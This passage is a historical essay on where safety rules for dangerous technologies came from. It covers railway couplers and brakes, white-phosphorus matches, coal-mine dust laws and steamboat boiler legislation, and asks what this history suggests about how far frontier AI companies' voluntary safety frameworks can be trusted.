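# Where technology safety rules came from: workers, public pressure and developers, and what this suggests for frontier AI

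## What counts as a guardrail, and how can its origin be traced?

Safety rules for dangerous technologies, from steamboats to genetic engineering, have come from strikes, public campaigns, disasters, lawsuits, government officials, and sometimes the people who built the technology. Which of these contributed most is disputed. The answer has some practical importance now because the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI companies) write their own safety policies. These policies, usually called safety frameworks, set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If the developers of earlier technologies generally made them safe of their own accord, a published framework is fair evidence of how a company will behave. If they mostly did so under pressure, how far a framework can be trusted depends largely on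 who is applying pressure to the company and whether they can keep it up.

### Terms and tests

A guardrail is any rule, device or practice that limits the harm a technology can do, whether or not the law requires it. A train brake is a guardrail, and so is the practice of testing the brake before the train leaves the yard. The developer is whoever invents, builds or sells the technology. A concession is a safety measure that a developer adopts although no law requires it, and it is pre-emptive if the developer aims to prevent a stricter law or a damaging campaign. Labour pressure comes from workers and their unions, who can strike, bargain, lobby, refuse tasks or resign. Public pressure comes from people outside the company, through campaigns, boycotts, press exposure, lawsuits and votes.

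Pressure from workers or campaigners usually works through regulation. Legislators or inspectors turn their demands into written rules, and companies comply with those rules. A rule written by regulators may therefore have originated with workers or campaigners, so tracing its origin requires looking at who was pushing the regulators. Officials also sometimes act on their own initiative, before many people have asked them to.

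People may also trace a guardrail to different origins because they have different events in mind: someone inventing a safety device, companies adopting it, or a government making it compulsory. For example, one person may credit George Westinghouse with safe trains and another may credit Congress without disagreeing. Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869 (Linda Hall Library, *The Transcontinental Railroad*). *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) reports that nearly all American passenger trains had switched to air brakes by 1877, but in 1889 fewer than 8 per cent of freight cars had the automatic kind. Congress made power brakes compulsory in 1893, and the requirement took full effect in 1900.

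Five questions help to trace where a particular rule came from.

1. Who proposed it? The useful answer is the earliest demand on record, since the official who signs a rule often arrives last.
2. Who resisted it? A developer that fought a rule was unlikely to adopt it unprompted, although some developers like a device and object only to the compulsion.
3. What happened just before it? A disaster, a strike, an election or a technical advance may have set the date. Something always happened just before, so timing alone proves little.
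4. Who paid? A rule that cost developers money and saved other people's limbs needs a different explanation from one that raised profits or burdened a competitor.
5. Would it have come anyway? The best evidence is what companies did before the rule applied to them, or in places and uses that it never covered.

The last question matters most and is the hardest to answer. American railway couplers and air brakes are a good test of all five questions, because the devices existed long before the law required them, and because the government counted the casualties. The case is unusually well documented, so it may not be typical.

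### Couplers and brakes before the law

Until the 1890s, most American freight cars were joined with a link and pin. A brakeman stepped between two cars as they rolled together, guided an iron link into place and dropped a pin through it. If the timing was off, the cars crushed his fingers or hand. *The Strongest Handshake In The World* (Invention & Technology, 2006) reports that brakemen told one reformer they could recognize a fellow trainman at a distance by his missing fingers. Braking was worse, because men had to climb onto the roofs of moving freight cars and run from one to the next, turning a brake wheel on each. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), an official history, reports that in 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died.

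These injuries cost employers very little. Courts usually denied damages if the worker had accepted the risk, had been partly at fault, or had been hurt by a fellow employee's mistake. In *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, the economic historian Mark Aldrich cites surveys from about 1900 that found that only about half of fatal injury cases brought any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

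A remedy already existed. Eli Janney, a dry goods clerk in Virginia, had patented a coupler in 1873 that worked like two hooked hands and closed when the cars met. The Pennsylvania Railroad put it on passenger cars from 1876 but left its 13,697 freight cars with links and pins, partly for a technical reason. Passenger cars mostly stayed on their own company's lines, whereas freight cars travelled across the national network, so a company that fitted new couplers would constantly have to join them to other companies' old ones. By 1887 there were more than 4,000 coupler patents to choose from, and every railway had a reason to wait for the others.

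The Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the middle managers who designed, bought and repaired the cars, could have broken the deadlock. Founded in 1867, it put off the coupler question year after year. In 1886, when some states already required safer couplers by law, the association still thought it best to wait for a satisfactory design, according to Scientific American's *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers*. It chose the Janney type as its standard in 1887, but only as a recommendation. The next year Janney's manufacturers waived part of the patent so that competitors could make compatible couplers. Even so, less than a tenth of freight cars had safety couplers in 1888, according to Invention & Technology. This was still a better record than that of most such bodies. Schwantes's *Knowledge Generation, Managerial Reform, and Self-Regulation in the Nineteenth-Century American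 Railroad Industry* reports that the railway industry's voluntary associations typically published some informative reports and faded away without real reforms.

Freight brakes needed more invention first. In an automatic air brake, pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. When the engine driver lets air out, reservoirs on each car force the brakes on. In the 1880s the air escaped only at the front, so on a fifty-car train the front cars began to stop while the rear cars kept rolling, and the shock could wreck them. The car builders and a sister association tested competing brakes at Burlington, Iowa, in the summers of 1886 and 1887, and none passed. Westinghouse then altered the valve so that each car vented its own air. That autumn the new brake stopped a fifty-car train from forty miles an hour within 500 feet, with almost no jolt.

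That last description comes from Lorenzo Coffin's *Safety Appliances on the Railroads* (1903). Coffin also recalls overhearing someone ask Godfrey Rhodes, the Burlington line's car-builder who ran the tests, why the railways were paying for them. Rhodes answered that the public would soon demand a law, that men like Coffin were stirring up the demand, and that the companies wanted to know what it would be safe to buy. If the story is accurate, the threat of regulation was already influencing the industry six years before Congress acted. The account deserves slightly less weight because it flatters Coffin and he wrote it down from memory some fifteen years later.

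### Who wanted the law, and who fought it

Coffin was an Iowa farmer and former army chaplain who became a state railroad commissioner in 1883. The commission had investigated accidents to passengers but not to trainmen, whose deaths an earlier report had called inevitable. Coffin decided that his oath of office covered trainmen too. He wrote to every religious and family paper in the country, once mailing more than two thousand letters in a day, and spoke to churches and at the car builders' conventions. He also drafted a law that Iowa passed in 1890, then spent several years lobbying Congress.

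Coffin called himself the chief actor in the movement and wrongly believed that nobody had campaigned before him. Matthias Forney, an engineer and editor, had campaigned against coupling injuries in a trade weekly during the 1870s, according to a history from the engineers' society ASME, and McDonald mentions an 1871 Senate resolution calling for a federal inquiry into railway deaths. Still, Coffin's drafts became the federal bills. He is hard to classify by origin because he began as an official acting on his own initiative, lost the post in about 1888, and continued as a private campaigner.

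The workers' role is less clear. Their unions, the railway brotherhoods, had developed partly to support injured members and the families of the dead. Invention & Technology calls them "surprisingly passive" about couplers. That is hard to reconcile with President Benjamin Harrison's message to Congress of December 1889, in Harrison's *State of the Union Addresses*, which cites a petition from nearly 10,000 brakemen asking for automatic brakes and couplers. Coffin reports that all the brotherhoods, with over a hundred thousand members, later passed resolutions for the law, though he also says he went to their conventions to ask for them. When one Iowa congressman voted against the bill, the railway employees of his district combined across party lines and, by Coffin's account, voted him out of a seat he had held by about seven thousand votes. The brotherhoods may have given the campaign most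 of its influence without leading it. They used petitions and votes, and these accounts mention no strike.

Other officials joined the effort early. In March 1889, state railroad commissioners meeting in Washington unanimously urged the new Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, to look for ways to prevent deaths from coupling and braking. President Harrison asked Congress for a law that December and kept asking. By 1892 both party platforms supported such a law, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *President Benjamin Harrison (1889-1893)*.

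Most of the railway companies opposed them, and the southern lines were the most hostile. Company presidents and general managers came to the hearings in large numbers, and many conceded that automatic couplers were desirable and would come. The president of the Pennsylvania Railroad told a Senate committee that his company was already fitting the devices as fast as it could and would finish before the bill's deadline. He said he wanted no legislation because railway men knew best what their workers' safety required. One senator found this so convincing that he left without hearing the other side. Five years after the bill became law, the same company had equipped about half its cars and asked for five more years to finish.

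Not all the railroads resisted. Coffin says that the Vanderbilt lines privately encouraged him. Companies that had spent money on new couplers still had to haul unequipped cars from other lines, so they stood to gain from a law that made every line fit them. Conflicting state laws gave others a reason to prefer a single federal standard. The House finally passed the bill by 181 votes to 85, a few more than the two-thirds it needed under the rules that day, and Harrison signed it on 2 March 1893.

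No single wreck explains the date of the law. In the preceding six years, a workable freight brake and a common coupler standard had appeared, so the companies could no longer say that the law demanded the impossible. The Interstate Commerce Commission had also begun to publish accident statistics. Before then, Coffin had estimated the national toll by scaling up Iowa's figures. State commissioners protested that he must be wrong, until those from Kentucky collected their own returns and found that the basis for his estimate was too low.

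The companies paid for the equipment, which their lobbyists had estimated would cost $25 to $30 million and which Coffin later put at $100 million or more. Until then, brakemen had borne the burden through injuries. One clause of the Act shifted that burden too, because an employee hurt by a car that did not comply with the Act was no longer considered to have accepted the risk merely by staying in the job.

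### Would it have come anyway?

U.S. Congress's *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* gave the companies nearly five years, until 1 January 1898, to comply. The Interstate Commerce Commission then extended the deadline to August 1900, bringing the grace period to more than seven years. Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones Safety* attributes the delay to hard economic times, and there was a depression in the mid-1890s. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) treats the delay as a sign of the industry's overwhelming power. Coffin noted sourly that the first company on the petition for more time had paid its regular 8 per cent dividend throughout.

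There is a serious case that the law only sped up a change already under way. Aldrich points out that the new equipment raised productivity as well as safety, and that the railways began to install it after 1888, before any federal law. According to research notes at Stanford University, 75 to 80 per cent of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes by 1891. The commercial motive may have been weaker than this suggests. Usselman cites the economic historian Albert Fishlow, who found that air brakes did much less for productivity than improvements such as steel rails. Usselman adds that managers at the time did not really know what the economic effect would be.

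The pace of adoption points the other way, though not conclusively. Automatic couplers were on less than 8 per cent of railway equipment in 1889, according to the official figures in Webb's *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*. The share was perhaps a quarter when the Act passed in 1893, 68 per cent by the middle of 1898, and 99.3 per cent by 1910. So the yearly gain roughly doubled after 1893, despite the depression. New devices often spread faster once they are established, and some of the acceleration would presumably have happened without Congress. But in April 1898 a Railroad Gazette item on safety appliances listed 42 companies that had equipped everything, most of them very small, and 127 that had taken no steps at all. After five years of inaction under a legal obligation, it is difficult to believe that those 127 were about to act voluntarily.

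Cars without automatic couplers mattered more than their numbers suggest, because an automatic coupler protects nobody unless the next car has one that fits. If cars mix at random, the share of couplings that are automatic on both sides is the square of the share of cars equipped. That is less than 1 per cent of couplings when 8 per cent of cars are fitted, about 6 per cent when a quarter are, and still under half when 68 per cent are. Real trains did not mix at random, but the arithmetic helps to explain why four years of voluntary fitting did not visibly reduce the death rate. Aldrich gives 1.73 coupling deaths per thousand trainmen in 1889, and the rate for 1893, worked out from the counts that McDonald reprints, is the same.

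The table shows what followed. The counts are those in McDonald, and the rates follow from them.

| Year | Trainmen employed | Killed in coupling | Injured in coupling | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 49 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 35 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 29 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 20 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 2,457 | 11 |
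| 1907 | 317,808 | 272 | 4,062 | 13 |

The first big drop, in 1894, came too early for the law to explain much of it. Traffic fell in the depression, and accidents generally rise and fall with the amount of work. A better comparison is between 1893 and 1907, the year with the most trainmen on the payroll. The injury rate was almost three quarters lower in 1907, and the true decline was probably larger because accidents were better reported in the later years. This decline was in one kind of accident, however. Falls, collisions and derailments continued to kill trainmen, so their death rate from all causes, by Aldrich's figures, dropped from 8.52 per thousand in 1889 to 6.45 in 1895 but rose again to 7.35 in 1901.

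One lawsuit shows what the legal requirement added to railroads' adoption of automatic couplers. On 5 August 1900, days after the Act took full effect, a Southern Pacific brakeman named Johnson lost his hand when he went between an engine and a dining car to join them. Both vehicles had automatic couplers, but they were of different makes and would not couple with each other. The lower courts sided with the company. In *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Co* (1904), the U.S. Supreme Court held that such couplers did not comply, because the law was meant to keep men from going between the cars.

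Passenger trains are the closest thing to a control group. The same companies put the same inventor's brake on almost all of them without a federal law, so railways could adopt a guardrail on their own when the people at risk were customers and the cars stayed on the company's own tracks. The larger northern and western lines would probably have adopted the brake for freight eventually. The rest of the network probably would not have, at least for many years, and until it did, brakemen on the lines that had adopted it would have been in danger too.

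### Power and progress

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a far broader claim, and the brakemen could be one example of it. *Power and Progress* (2023) argues that new technology has served the many only where there was countervailing power, meaning that organised groups such as unions or voters could check the power of companies. The book disputes what it calls the productivity bandwagon, the belief that better technology eventually raises wages and living standards for everybody. In an interview, Viswanath's *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, Johnson says that these gains took about 120 years to arrive in industrial Britain, from the 1720s to the 1840s, and that six-year-olds were still pushing coal carts underground at the end of that period. Trade unions were illegal for much of that time and few people could vote. Then workers organised and politics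 opened up. British wages rose by more than 120 per cent between 1840 and 1900, while productivity rose by 90 per cent, according to *Live Long and Prosper*, Loungani's (2023) review of the book.

This is mostly an argument about pay and working conditions, and applying it to accidents requires some care. A pay rise moves money from the owner to the worker. A coupler may both prevent hand injuries and speed up work in the yard, so owner and worker can both want it, and power might matter less for safety than for wages. But power might matter more for safety in a trade where a crushed hand costs the employer almost nothing.

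The last part of the book predicts that companies will use AI to replace workers for little gain in output. The economist Joshua Gans raises a serious objection in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, arguing that the gains were already large, citing programmers whose productivity had risen by as much as half, and that there was no sign of companies adopting AI short-sightedly. The growth of AI coding since then has strengthened his point about productivity. But Gans accepts much of the book's historical argument and calls its case against technological inevitability compelling.

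The history also has a weakness, because "countervailing power" is a broad term. Acemoglu's account of the post-war United States includes democracy, unions, antitrust enforcement and a supportive regulatory environment. With a list that long, almost any improvement will coincide with some form of countervailing power, and the railway law fits only if we count a stubborn Iowa commissioner along with the brotherhoods. To contradict the thesis, a case would have to show developers adopting a costly guardrail without any strike, campaign, lawsuit or threatened law.

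## What safety rules did workers win?

The railway brotherhoods supported the coupler law with petitions and votes. Workers can apply more pressure by striking. A famous strike at a London match factory did not get the poison removed from the matches, but an unauthorised strike by West Virginia coal miners changed state law in about three weeks. American unions then helped win a general workplace safety law in 1970, mainly by lobbying.

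### Phossy jaw and the match strike

For most of the nineteenth century, the cheapest match that would strike on any surface had white phosphorus in its head. Workers breathed phosphorus vapour as they mixed the paste, dipped the sticks and packed the matches. After months or years of this, some developed phosphorus necrosis, which they called phossy jaw. Ward (1926), in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*, describes how it progressed. The gums swelled and ulcerated, and the teeth loosened and fell out. Then the jawbone slowly died, and pus drained through channels in the cheek. The infection could reach the eye socket or the lining of the brain. Surgeons could do little except cut out the dead bone, and some patients lost the whole jaw.

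Doctors disagreed about how the poison entered the body. Many thought the fumes got in through decayed teeth, which implied that a factory with a good dentist could safely keep using white phosphorus. Two large British match works hired dentists, and the Home Office later accepted dental examinations in place of medical ones. But Ward also cites physicians who reported the disease in a match maker with sound teeth.

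In July 1888 about 1,400 women and girls walked out of the Bryant & May match factory in Bow, east London. The social activist Annie Besant had published an article about conditions there, and the workers had refused to sign the managers' denial. The company then dismissed one of them. When the managers offered to take her back, the strikers also demanded an end to fines (threepence for dirty feet, a shilling for a burnt match on the bench) and other pay deductions. They had struck over pay and fines three times earlier in the decade and lost. This time, with Besant's help and a lot of publicity, they won in about two weeks.

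The strike settlement included one safety measure, a separate room for meals, so that phosphorus would not get into the food. But the terms did not restrict the use of white phosphorus, and Bryant & May did not announce that it had stopped using it until 1901. The company had been making safety matches with harmless red phosphorus since 1855, but they cost more and could not compete with the poisonous kind. The Salvation Army opened a factory in 1891 to make safer matches at better wages, but its matches initially cost three times as much as ordinary ones. The factory closed after ten years and Bryant & May took it over.

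Competition between countries had the same effect. Each had a reason to wait for the others before banning the poison, much as the American railways had with couplers. Finland banned it in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, but the larger producers held back. According to a report published by the US Bureau of Labor (1910), Belgian manufacturers said in 1895 that they would welcome a ban as soon as other countries adopted one. Sweden banned the sale of poisonous matches at home but let its factories export them, including to the United States.

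France acted sooner. The state owned the match industry and had to pay for poisoning cases, so it developed a substitute, sesquisulphide of phosphorus, and banned white phosphorus in 1897. The Bureau of Labor attributed this to business policy. Workers probably deserve some credit too, because the French match workers' union campaigned against the poison in the 1890s.

The International Association for Labour Legislation, a network of reformers, secured a conference at Berne in 1906, where seven countries signed a treaty banning the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Britain did not sign. It had tried strict regulations and good inspection for about a decade, but workers still got the disease. Parliament passed a ban in December 1908, which took effect on 1 January 1910, more than 21 years after the strike. The strike had made the match workers a public cause, which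 may have helped, but investigators, reformers and officials did most of the work of getting rid of the poison.

### Was Diamond Match generous?

In the United States, organised workers had even less to do with it. The campaign came from the American Association for Labor Legislation, a group founded by academic economists. Its secretary, John Andrews, wrote the Bureau of Labor's report and found records of more than 100 cases of phossy jaw, although some manufacturers claimed that the disease had not existed in a serious form for twenty years. Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017) quotes Alice Hamilton, a pioneer of industrial medicine, recalling that doctors had also assured her American factories were too clean for the disease.

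One company had already sold thousands of boxes of safer, non-poisonous matches, but dropped them because the public did not ask for them and they cost slightly more (less than 5 per cent, according to its president). However, the Diamond Match Company held the American patent on sesquisulphide, a safer substitute for white phosphorus.

The Constitution was also an obstacle. *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss, 1994) explains that no state wanted to act first, for fear that the industry would move to another state, and that the federal government had no power to regulate manufacturing within a state. But Congress could levy taxes, so the reformers drafted a bill to tax the poisonous matches out of existence, and Representative John Esch introduced it in 1910.

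Diamond then let its competitors use the patent, though probably not purely out of generosity. Ward and the Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas*, both official histories, say the company did so "generously", but by January 1910 the patent's owner had offered in writing to share it on equal terms only if the law prohibited white phosphorus. Moss cites a letter in which Henry Farnam, an economist and leading member of the association, recalled that Diamond began to cooperate only after the association had documented cases among Diamond's own workers. The company had previously denied these cases, and its dentist had apparently overlooked them to keep his position.

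Diamond then offered its competitors a licence. Asked at a congressional hearing whether they had accepted because it was sound business or because they felt compelled, their representative replied, "Through fear of impending legislation." Diamond revised the terms in December 1910 and assigned the patent to trustees. At the trustees' request, President William Howard Taft called on the company to abandon the patent. Diamond did so on 28 January 1911, according to Appalachian History.

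Farnam was writing in 1916 and had some interest in crediting the association, but the letter fits the rest of the record. If Congress had banned white phosphorus while Diamond held the patent, the rest of the industry would have depended on Diamond, so Congress was unlikely to vote for a ban. Diamond had come to want one, since it would impose the same costs on its competitors, and it probably had to give up the patent to get it. Generosity may help to explain why Diamond surrendered the patent outright instead of charging a modest fee, but by then the president was also asking it to give up the patent.

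The House passed the tax by 162 votes to 31 on 28 March 1912, according to the roll-call database Voteview, and it became law on 9 April. The rate was two cents per hundred matches, starting in July 1913. A box of 500 to 1,000 matches usually sold for about five cents, so the tax added ten to twenty cents. Moss concludes that business leaders were important to the reform but depended on the reformers to start it and keep it going.

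The law covered only matches, so fireworks makers offer a rough test of what companies would have done without it. Three American fireworks makers were still using white phosphorus in the 1920s, though phossy jaw was notorious by then. Cases had appeared in the industry, and Ward's report came from the federal investigation that followed. A substitute may have been harder to find for fireworks than for matches, but knowledge of the disease had not been enough to make these companies stop.

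### Farmington and the black lung strike

Early on 20 November 1968, an explosion struck the Consol No. 9 coal mine near Farmington, West Virginia, with 99 men underground. Twenty-one escaped. Rescuers could not control the fires, and after ten days the company sealed the mine to cut off the fires' air supply, with the other 78 men still inside. Television crews filmed the smoke and the waiting families. Tony Boyle, president of the United Mine Workers of America, came to the site and praised the company's cooperation on safety.

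Congress had passed mining laws after earlier explosions. Dust probably killed more miners, but slowly and out of sight. Black lung, the scarring caused by coal and rock dust, makes breathing steadily harder until some miners cannot walk across a room. Miners had long known that older men ran out of breath, but many doctors blamed asthma or smoking, or told them it was normal for the job. West Virginia paid no compensation for lung disease caused by coal dust alone.

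In the winter after Farmington, three doctors, I. E. Buff, Donald Rasmussen and Hawey Wells, toured the coalfields and told meetings of miners that the dust was disabling them and that the state owed them compensation. In January 1969 miners formed the West Virginia Black Lung Association and raised money for a lawyer to draft a bill. The union's leaders saw the association as a rival. They had accepted mechanisation years earlier, although the new cutting machines raised more dust. A royalty on each ton of coal paid for the union's health and pension fund, so anything that slowed production cost the union money.

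On 18 February miners at one mine in Raleigh County walked out. The strike spread to about 40,000 miners, nearly every one in the state, in breach of their contract and against their union's orders. Strikers marched on the state capitol while the legislature was sitting, and most stayed out until Governor Arch Moore signed a black lung law on 11 March. The law made the disease grounds for compensation and made it easier for long-serving miners to show that their work had caused it, but it did not limit the dust.

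Congress did that in the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, which President Richard Nixon signed on 30 December 1969. Its main provisions were unusually strong:

- Federal inspectors had to inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year.
- An inspector who found an imminent danger could order miners out on the spot, without going to court.
- Mines had to keep dust below 3 milligrams per cubic metre of air from mid-1970 and below 2 milligrams from the end of 1972.
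- Miners whom black lung had totally disabled, and the widows of those it had killed, could claim federal payments.

The miners deserve only part of the credit. President Lyndon Johnson had sent Congress a stronger mine safety bill in September 1968, two months before the Farmington explosion, and the explosion would probably have led to some kind of law even without a strike. Farmington's widows lobbied for one too. The compensation for lung disease is the part of the Act most clearly due to the strike, since the explosion does not explain it. Nixon disliked the cost of those payments, and after he threatened a veto, some West Virginia miners walked out again and a group of the widows went to Washington. The dust limit is harder to attribute to the strike, because federal health officials were already recommending one.

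Members of the United Mine Workers made black lung an urgent political issue while their leaders were telling them to go back to work. In 1972 they voted out the union's president, Boyle, and replaced him with Arnold Miller, a leader of the black lung movement. Grist's *As black lung disease surges, the Trump administration proposes ‘deregulatory’ protections* credits the union with agitating for protections against the disease, which is partly right because the union did lobby for a federal law.

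### Fifty years of waiting for a silica rule

The 1969 Act mainly targeted coal dust. Silica, which miners release when they cut through sandstone to reach the coal, is about twenty times more toxic. Regulators controlled it in coal mines only indirectly, with no separate silica limit. They lowered the limit on total dust when the dust contained more than 5 per cent quartz, the usual form of silica. The limit in milligrams was 10 divided by the percentage of quartz. If the dust was 10 per cent quartz, the limit was 1 milligram of dust, which would contain 100 micrograms of silica.

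Federal health experts recommended a silica limit of 50 micrograms as early as 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After decades of delays and broken promises, coal miners hail rule* (2023), which attributes the delay partly to lobbying by coal and other industries. The Mine Safety and Health Administration adopted that limit in April 2024. The rule applied to all mines and made overexposure to silica a violation in itself. KIOS's *New federal safety rules on silica dust aim to protect miners' lungs* (2024) reports that the agency acted after several news organisations had exposed thousands of cases of severe disease. The reporting and complaints from safety advocates also led the agency to add to the final rule a duty to report overexposure. The union supported the rule, but this time miners did not strike for it.

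Coal companies were supposed to start complying in April 2025. That month the Trump administration paused enforcement, and a federal appeals court put the rule on hold while it considered challenges from the mining industry. In April 2026 the agency delayed enforcement indefinitely, according to KFF Health News' *Black Lung Disease Remains a Threat, but Federal Officials Delay Effort*. In November 2026 it proposed rewriting the rule. The table compares the two versions, using details from WKYU's *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (2026).

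| | 2024 rule | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Limit, in micrograms per cubic metre | 50 | 50 |
| Level above which a company can be fined | 50 | about 60, to allow for measurement error |
| Samples that can lead to a fine | the company's own and the inspectors' | the inspectors' only |
| How often companies must test | quarterly | as often as the company thinks necessary |
| Medical exam for new miners outside coal | required | not required |

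The Department of Labor calls the changes practical and based on risk, and estimates they would save mine operators $28.7 million a year, more than 90 per cent of it outside coal mining. The National Mining Association, which says it supports the stricter limit, has welcomed the proposal.

Leaving the limit at 50 does less to protect miners if nobody measures the dust. Sisk, in *Black Lung Activists Hope That ‘Reforms Are Imminent’*, cites an analysis by the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, an advocacy group, which found that the agency was sampling only half of active coal mines for silica. Of the mines it sampled, 17 per cent were over the 2024 limit. Under the proposal, a company whose own tests showed silica above the limit would not be fined unless an inspector also found it. The agency will hold a hearing on 15 December 2026, so the final rule could still change.

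The delay comes as black lung is becoming more common. Federal researchers reported in August 2026 that almost one in three central Appalachian miners with at least 25 years underground had the disease, up from one in five in 2018 and less than one in ten in 1999. Miners have also lost much of the power they had in 1969. The American coal industry now employs only about as many people as went on strike in West Virginia that year, and few miners in central Appalachia belong to the union. KFF Health News reports that Gary Hairston, a retired miner and black lung campaigner, lobbies regularly but rarely gets to see legislators in person.

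### The 1970 Act

Most other American workers had no comparable federal protection in 1969. They depended on state rules and inspectors, which varied widely. President Johnson had proposed a general federal safety law in 1968, but business groups opposed it and Congress did not pass it.

Tony Mazzocchi, the legislative director of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union, wanted to show Congress what workers were exposed to inside plants. Starting in New Jersey in March 1969, he held a series of meetings where union members described the dusts, fumes and liquids they worked with, and scientists explained how these might be affecting them. Many of the workers knew a chemical only by its trade name. The union transcribed the workers' accounts and used them in lobbying, and some of the workers testified in Congress.

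The United Steelworkers and the AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions, had more influence in Congress than Mazzocchi's union and probably did more of the detailed bargaining. By then Nixon also supported a law, so the dispute was largely about who would control it. Nixon wanted an independent board to write the standards, and the unions wanted the Labor Department to do it. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which Nixon signed on 29 December 1970, the department writes and enforces the standards, and an independent commission hears employers' appeals.

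Employers also won important limits on enforcement in the 1970 Act. A mine inspector can clear a dangerous area immediately, but an inspector under the Act has to ask a court for an order. The Act also sets no minimum number of inspections, so a factory may go years without one. Miners had won stronger rules than other workers, probably in large part because of the explosion and the strike.

The Department of Labor's history traces the design of the 1970 law to Wisconsin, which in 1911 created a commission that could write safety rules without returning to the legislature each time. The economist John Commons, who helped draft the Wisconsin law, was a leading member of the association behind the match tax. Unions supplied much of the pressure in 1970, but academics and state officials had developed this way of making rules decades earlier.

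### From a grievance to a law

Workers are usually the first people exposed to a hazard, but they do not always know what it is, and those who know may be afraid to talk. In the American match factories, one forewoman blamed phossy jaw on sulphur. Federal agents mostly questioned managers and workers inside 15 factories and found 16 definite cases. Andrews visited workers' homes around three factories and found 82. Even at home, many workers were terrified that they would lose their jobs if they talked. Buff, Rasmussen and Wells played a similar role for the miners, who had the symptoms but needed someone with medical authority to say what had caused them.

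Strikes work quickly, but they tend to win only what the strikers ask for. The women at Bryant & May ended the fines deducted from their wages each week. They might have won more on phosphorus if they had demanded it, although a company that gave up the poison alone would still have had to compete with cheaper matches. The miners asked for a law, which put the cost on every coal company in the state and which the legislature could pass within weeks.

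A law also lets workers act on what they know about hazards after a strike is over. Both the 1969 and 1970 Acts gave workers the right to request an inspection and to have a representative accompany the inspector, and barred employers from punishing them for complaining. In 1973 Mazzocchi's union sought more, asking the oil companies for joint health and safety committees. Most agreed, but Shell refused. Several thousand Shell workers struck for about four months with the support of environmental groups, then settled for a weaker version than the other companies had accepted.

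## What safety rules followed disasters and public campaigns?

Passengers, patients and drivers cannot go on strike, they rarely know one another, and most learn of a hazard only when it hurts somebody. In the United States, their main safety laws followed widely reported disasters or scandals. But Congress had usually received a similar proposal years earlier, and the first law it passed was usually weak.

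### The Moselle and the Act of 1838

Most steamboats on the western rivers (the Mississippi and its tributaries) used high-pressure boilers, which sometimes burst. After the Aetna exploded in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, a House committee produced a bill, but Congress had other business and let it drop. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826, and several states followed. But Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* points out that these laws covered only travel within each state, while steamboats crossed state lines all the time.

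Nobody was sure why boilers burst. One theory was that the water inside broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. After an explosion on the steamboat Helen McGregor killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to test the theories. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry. By 1836 they had disproved the hydrogen theory and shown that a boiler could explode violently without a sudden rise in pressure.

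They also gave Congress a draft law. It would have set a minimum thickness for boiler plates and required inspectors to test each boiler at three times its normal working pressure, according to Mashaw's legal history *Administration and “The Democracy”* (2008). In such a test, the inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps up the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks instead of exploding.

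Presidents Andrew Jackson and Martin Van Buren both asked for a steamboat safety law. In May 1837 a fire on the steamboat Ben Sherrod killed an estimated 120 to 175 people on the Mississippi (US Deadly Events, *1837 — May 8, Steamer Ben Sherrod fire/explosions*). Brockman's history of the steamboat debates dates the first version of the eventual bill to that December, and the Senate passed a bill early in 1838.

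On 25 April, all four of the Moselle's boilers exploded as the steamboat left the landing at Cincinnati. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) puts the deaths at 151, while *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) gives 81, based on an 1856 steamboat directory. The day after the explosion, the mayor of Cincinnati held a meeting that called on Congress to act. The House, which had not yet voted on the bill, then passed it, and it became law on 7 July.

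U.S. Congress's *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* (1838) was a poor law. It required federal district judges to appoint inspectors, who would examine boilers every six months and certify whether they were "sound and fit for use". It did not define those words or require a pressure test. Congress had left out nearly all the technical provisions in the Franklin Institute's draft. The rules on lifeboats and fire hoses applied at sea and on the lakes but not on rivers, where the Moselle had been running.

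For the rest, Congress relied on the fear of going to court. A burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and a crew member whose carelessness killed someone could get ten years' hard labour. This did not work either. Ten years later the commissioner of patents, Edmund Burke, asked customs officers and others what had gone wrong. Burke's report, which Mashaw summarises, listed several faults:

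- The judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people they appointed.
- Inspectors earned five dollars from the owner for each inspection and nothing otherwise, so they competed for business. Captains could shop around several districts for the most lenient one.
- The law expected one person to judge both hulls and boilers, and hardly anyone understood both.
- Juries would not convict an engineer of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. Prosecutors brought 18 cases in ten years and won nine, and six of the nine defendants later had their penalties reduced or cancelled.

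Some of the 1838 law's few specific rules were mistakes. Congress required iron rods or chains for steering, because ropes could burn through, but the boats handled so badly that it dropped the requirement in 1843. Langlois and fellow economists compared explosions with traffic on the western rivers and found that the law had no measurable effect.

### The Henry Clay and the Act of 1852

On 28 July 1852 the steamboat Henry Clay caught fire on the Hudson while racing another steamboat, and at least seventy people died. *Burning of the Steamer Henry Clay*, which reached North Carolina readers in the Weekly Commercial by 6 August, described how flames surrounded the machinery in under a minute and cut off the front of the boat from the back. Congress passed a new steamboat law on 30 August, 33 days after the fire.

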